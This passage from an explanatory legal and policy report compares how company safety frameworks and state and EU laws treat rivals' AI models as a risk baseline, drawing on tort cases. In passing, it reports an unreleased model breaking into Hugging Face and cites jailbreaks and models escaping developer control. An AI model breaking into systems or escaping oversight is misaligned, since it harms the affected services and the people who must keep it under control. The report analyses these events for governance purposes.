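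Another mixed rule uses a baseline from a fixed date. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes "static historical standards" as one of two approaches to baseline risk, along with marginal-risk assessments. For example, one criterion in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. Each of the five interchangeable models would add 100 units of harm instead of zero if the baseline predated all of them. In the second example, the last release would count as 114% riskier than the starting point instead of 10% riskier than its predecessor.

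A frozen baseline eventually becomes unrealistic, though. If a regulator had frozen it just before Log4Shell became public, a model that found the flaw today would still look dangerous. Testers would also find it harder each year to reconstruct what a novice could have done when the baseline was set. The regulator could update the baseline to reflect better defences, but would then have to decide which other changes to include.

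One way to make that decision is to exclude other AI models from the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) let the company reduce a model's required safeguards if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not because of other companies' language models. Anthropic said it excluded them to avoid a "race to the bottom", though it later changed the rule. This baseline works well for Log4Shell, because ordinary scanners can lower the rating. It also stops the five companies from using one another's models as an excuse.

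The line between AI and other tools is hard to maintain. If a rival's model finds a flaw and someone publishes it, ordinary scanners will soon detect it, so AI has changed the supposedly AI-free baseline. Excluding AI from the baseline also doesn't solve the third example, since a developer might have to block something that criminals can easily get elsewhere. The AI-free baseline is still better than rivals' current models for deciding whether a model needs strong safeguards. Once those safeguards are in place, comparisons with rivals can help engineers decide which repairs are most urgent.

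### What the tort cases can contribute

The tort cases support limits that don't depend entirely on what rivals do. *The T.J. Hooper* and *Helling v. Carey* allow a court to find a common practice careless. But the Hand formula leaves some room for comparison, because a safeguard prevents less harm if criminals can easily use another model.

*Kingston*, the case of the two fires, resembles the first invented example because each fire added no harm beyond what the other would have caused. Williams and colleagues give a similar example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each company could argue that its precautions would not have saved the worker, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The companies in these examples actually exposed the victim to the danger, whereas a rival's model that the criminal never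 used raises the separate causation problem discussed earlier.

None of these cases shows where a regulator should set a ceiling. Judge Hand had to decide whether two tugs should have had working radios, not how many barges the coastal trade could lose each year. A court usually considers one injury that has already happened and the precautions that might have prevented it. A regulator has to consider many possible attacks, most of which will never happen. The regulator must also count the honest uses that a limit would prevent, including those of people who would never appear in a lawsuit.

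A regulator with the necessary legal power can bind all the developers it oversees before anyone is hurt, as the third example requires. A damages award against one company puts pressure on the others but doesn't require them to change. Lawsuits can still improve the regulator's estimates, because the evidence may show how criminals obtained help and which safeguards failed.

Following a relative threshold can also hurt a developer in court. If it installs a safeguard and later weakens it because a competitor's is worse, its own records will show that it knew about the danger. Williams and colleagues point out that the developer would then struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

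## What company frameworks and statutes say about rivals' models

Most leading AI companies have written rules that let them require less of themselves when a rival's safeguards are weak. California's law is stricter on one point, since it doesn't let a developer dismiss the risk from dangerous information merely because another AI model also gives it out. But it lets each company choose its own safeguards, so a company can still reserve the right to relax them after a rival's release. The European Union's Code of Practice leaves less room for this, though its wording is open to argument.

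Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

### OpenAI

OpenAI added a clause on rivals to the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat.

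The clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

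These conditions are demanding if OpenAI takes them literally. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of criminals and a rival's stop 50%. If 100 criminals try OpenAI's model first and everyone it stops then tries the rival's, a total of about 53 succeed. If OpenAI weakens its safeguards to stop only 55%, they are still more protective than the rival's, but about 73 criminals succeed. The total rises even though every criminal was willing to switch, because the rival's safeguards would have stopped some of them. In this example, weakening OpenAI's safeguards adds risk unless the rival's stop nobody, which is most likely with an open-weight model.

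OpenAI also considers rivals in a less prominent part of the framework. Before a release, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. One factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other companies protect comparable models. The conditions about public notice and staying ahead of the rival do not apply to this step, so OpenAI could give some weight to a rival's weak safeguards without formally invoking the clause. The committee only advises the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the decision, and the board can reverse it.

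Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework on 18 August. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI thought another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework, the first of its models to receive that rating. The clause on rivals also applies at the Critical level, so a reckless competitor could in principle give OpenAI a reason to relax its strictest safeguards.

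OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's law and the European Code. Its rules for accepting risk don't mention competitors' safeguards. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't release the model without further safeguards. If OpenAI decided to relax safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to satisfy these rules.

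### Anthropic

Anthropic's position has changed more than OpenAI's. Its original 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions in response to another developer only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic said it would also press for regulation in the United States.

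Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy presented some of those industry-wide recommendations as commitments that Anthropic would keep on its own.

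If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, whatever its rivals do. It also recommends a higher standard for all developers, under which each would make a strong argument that its model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

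Anthropic can take rivals' models into account in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Each report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic may conclude that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk but go ahead partly because its own models add little. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what the benefits are, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must both approve the report.

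Anthropic's framework is more open about marginal risk than any of the other companies' frameworks. Readers of Anthropic's report should be able to learn that the total danger is high even if the company's own share is small. But Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the comparison with rivals played a major role in its reasoning.

The policy also includes promises about competitors, two of which concern models capable enough to automate AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor near that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. If Anthropic has close competitors and one of them lacks strong safeguards, neither promise applies and Anthropic has no commitment to delay,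 although it says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a safeguard adopted by a competitor if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. Under this promise, a rival's better safeguard can raise the standard for Anthropic. A plaintiff trying to prove a reasonable alternative design would look for evidence of such a safeguard.

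None of the policy's four capability thresholds specifically covers criminals' use of a model for cyberattacks, so the policy would have given officials little help in deciding what Anthropic should do about the Fable 5 jailbreak.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, Google DeepMind decides whether a model has become dangerous enough to need special safeguards against misuse by comparing it with a world without generative AI. Rivals' models therefore don't affect that decision. But when the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If similar models have few safeguards, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

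It may also accept weaker protection against theft of a model's weights if comparable public models are less secure. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it does not list rivals' safeguards among the factors in a release decision, perhaps because the main danger from those models doesn't depend on criminals choosing between products.

Google DeepMind attaches none of OpenAI's conditions to these comparisons. It doesn't promise to announce that a rival's weakness influenced a decision, or to stay more protective than the rival. An "appropriate governance function" inside the company makes the decision. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for a thin governance section and rules that depend on internal judgment. In September 2025, Google DeepMind did drop a broad exception from the February 2025 version, under which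 its adoption of the protocols could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. None of the five interchangeable models in the earlier invented example would be critical, because a criminal could use another. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice. Microsoft and Amazon use looser wording. Microsoft compares its models with available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon compares its models with existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

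### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". More than $1 billion in property damage also qualifies. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

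- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", but only if people can get it "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that others can adapt to many tasks. If a jailbroken model repeats instructions from a public textbook, the resulting risk doesn't count as catastrophic. If the only other source of the instructions is a rival's chatbot, the risk can still count.

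The exclusion has gaps. If someone posts a rival model's answer on a public website, a developer could argue that the information now has a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't apply when a model carries out an attack itself. More importantly for jailbreaks, a cyberattack meets the definition only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a jailbroken model step by step could do enormous damage that falls outside it.

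SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk. It requires a large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework describing its thresholds and safeguards, and to follow it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. These duties do not forbid a clause like OpenAI's. A developer could therefore relax its safeguards under such a clause without violating its framework or the law, though the same change might violate both if the framework had no such clause.

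New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide what was reasonable, and developers could have offered rivals' practices as evidence. The amended act drops that ban and largely follows California's approach, including its definitions, so both states probably treat a rival's model the same way.

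Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and is broadly similar. It also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could be well placed to check a company's claim that a rival's safeguards were weaker, but only with reliable information about the rival.

### The European Union

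The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for models to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than a fixed threshold of 10^25 computing operations. A model that falls far behind the leaders might therefore escape the strictest rules while remaining just as dangerous, but its developer would have to overcome the presumption.

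The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs the Code may release a model only if it determines that the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. Its safeguards must also be robust enough against deliberate attacks, expressly including jailbreaking.

"Stemming from the model" could mean all the harm the model would help cause, or only the harm it adds to what rivals' models already make possible. The first reading is more natural, since harm that a criminal does with one model stems from that model even if the criminal could have used another. But Williams and colleagues think the Code leaves open whether companies may use competitors as a baseline for safety. The Code's rules on theft of model weights are clearer and appear to allow comparison with open-weight models.

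A developer can also do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but it may not accept more risk than it otherwise could. It must know a lot about how the reference model works and is safeguarded, and must have no good reason to think that model's risks unacceptable, so it can't rely on a comparison with a careless rival's model. Companies will seldom know that much about a competitor's closed model, so in practice most will use their own earlier models.

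The Code also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as being at the forefront of research, governance and technology. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interprets this to mean that developers have to meet and exceed best practice. This standard is nearly the opposite of the old Pennsylvania rule in *Titus v. Bradford*, which made ordinary usage the test of care. If researchers had demonstrated a much better classifier, a weak one would not be state of the art just because every developer had it.

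### The texts compared

| Text | Baseline | Do other AI models count? | Who decides | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021, for the High biological and chemical level | Yes, in judging and lowering safeguards | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Any use of the clause on rivals, with information showing that OpenAI remains more protective |
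| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Absolute risk, plus marginal risk in some cases | Yes, but not for its basic chemical and biological safeguards | Chief executive and a safety officer; also the board and Trust if the comparison is a major factor | Absolute risk, and the comparison if Anthropic relies on it when industry-wide risk is high |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | A world without generative AI, for misuse thresholds | Yes, in release and security decisions | An internal governance body | No promise to announce reliance on a rival |
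| Meta, February 2025 | What could happen without this particular model | Apparently, in the threshold itself | Meta | Whatever SB 53 requires |
| California, SB 53 | Information available from sources other than foundation models | Not as sources of information | The developer sets thresholds; the state attorney general enforces | Its framework, changes with reasons, and serious incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended; Illinois, SB 315 | Broadly similar to California's | Probably as in California | The developer; Illinois adds outside auditors | Frameworks and serious incidents |
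| EU Code of Practice | Acceptable risk from the model | Unclear for safety; yes for some security rules | The developer, under the EU's AI Office | A report to the AI Office on each model |

### The dispute over these clauses

Anthropic makes the fullest case for taking rivals into account. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Google DeepMind similarly says that some safeguards are much less effective unless the whole industry adopts them.

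Critics fear these clauses let every company use the others as an excuse. When OpenAI published its clause, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

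They describe two ways standards could fall. One careless release could lead many companies to lower their safeguards at the same time. Each might correctly judge that its own change would do little extra harm, without counting the changes the others were about to make. Small increases in risk could also add up unnoticed, as in the earlier example of releases that were each 10% riskier than the last.

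OpenAI limits this decline by promising to stay more protective than the rival. A company that keeps such a promise can't become less protective than the rival it cites, so companies with similar clauses could not keep lowering one another's standards indefinitely. But the least careful developer would still determine how far standards could fall, and that developer might have no framework at all.

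The developers' argument is convincing when a capable open-weight model is already available, because nobody can recall it and one company's restraint won't remove it. The argument is weaker for closed models because a rival can repair them within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable, whereas a company that has relaxed its own safeguards may take longer to restore them. Caution can also help a company compete. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that early investment prepares a company for later regulation.

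Neither side thinks voluntary clauses are the best long-term answer. Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide which developers must prove that their systems are safe and whether the proof is good enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called on the industry to set competition aside and hinted at a joint safety plan (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared standards. Binding rules would make these clauses mostly unnecessary. Until such rules exist, the company judging whether a rival has made its safeguards pointless is usually the one that benefits from lowering them.

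### Whether anyone has used such a clause

No company appears to have publicly lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI promised to announce any use of its clause and does not seem to have announced one. It used marginal-risk reasoning in deciding to release gpt-oss, which it compared with other open-weight models, but it did not present this as lowering its safeguards under the clause.

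Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". But it had already stopped promising to meet some standards on its own, because it thought that situation was likely enough to prepare for. Competition can therefore weaken a company's commitments before any rival has released a dangerous model.

Google DeepMind's silence is less informative because the company never promised to announce when a rival's weakness had influenced a decision. It could have relied on such comparisons several times without the public knowing.

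### A company's own framework as evidence against it

A framework can help a plaintiff prove several parts of a negligence case. A company that named a danger and set a threshold for it can hardly claim later that the danger was unforeseeable. If the framework describes a safeguard the company once used, that is good evidence that the safeguard was feasible.

A company that breaks its own framework is not negligent for that reason alone. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man returning to his seat in the dark fell onto another member of the audience, who argued that the opera house had not followed its own seating rules. New York's highest court ruled for the opera house, explaining that breaking an internal rule is not automatically negligent, and that the breach isn't evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. Otherwise companies would be safer in court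 if they promised as little as possible.

An AI developer could use the same argument if it missed an unusually ambitious target. Suppose its framework required a classifier to withstand 1,000 hours of expert attack, and experts broke it after 900. The developer could say that reasonable care required much less. The argument would be weaker if the developer had promised to test every model before release and then skipped the test, because reasonable care probably requires testing anyway.

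A clause on rivals offers a developer only limited protection. The developer can say that it kept its promises, but reserving the right to act carelessly doesn't make careless conduct reasonable. If OpenAI used its clause, a plaintiff would learn from its public announcement when and why it had lowered its safeguards. The analysis behind the decision could still help OpenAI dispute causation if that analysis showed convincingly that criminals would have succeeded with the rival's model.

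Companies may also worry that improving a framework after an attack will look like an admission. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars plaintiffs from using such improvements to prove negligence or a design defect. A judge may still admit them for another purpose, such as proving that a safeguard was feasible if the company disputes that.

SB 53 gives frameworks more force in California. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow its own framework or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, but a victim might argue in a separate negligence case that breaking the statute is evidence of carelessness. The developer would reply that the law mainly requires transparency and was not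 meant to set a standard of care for lawsuits. A court could accept that reply and still let the jury see the framework, along with whatever the company had written about its rivals.
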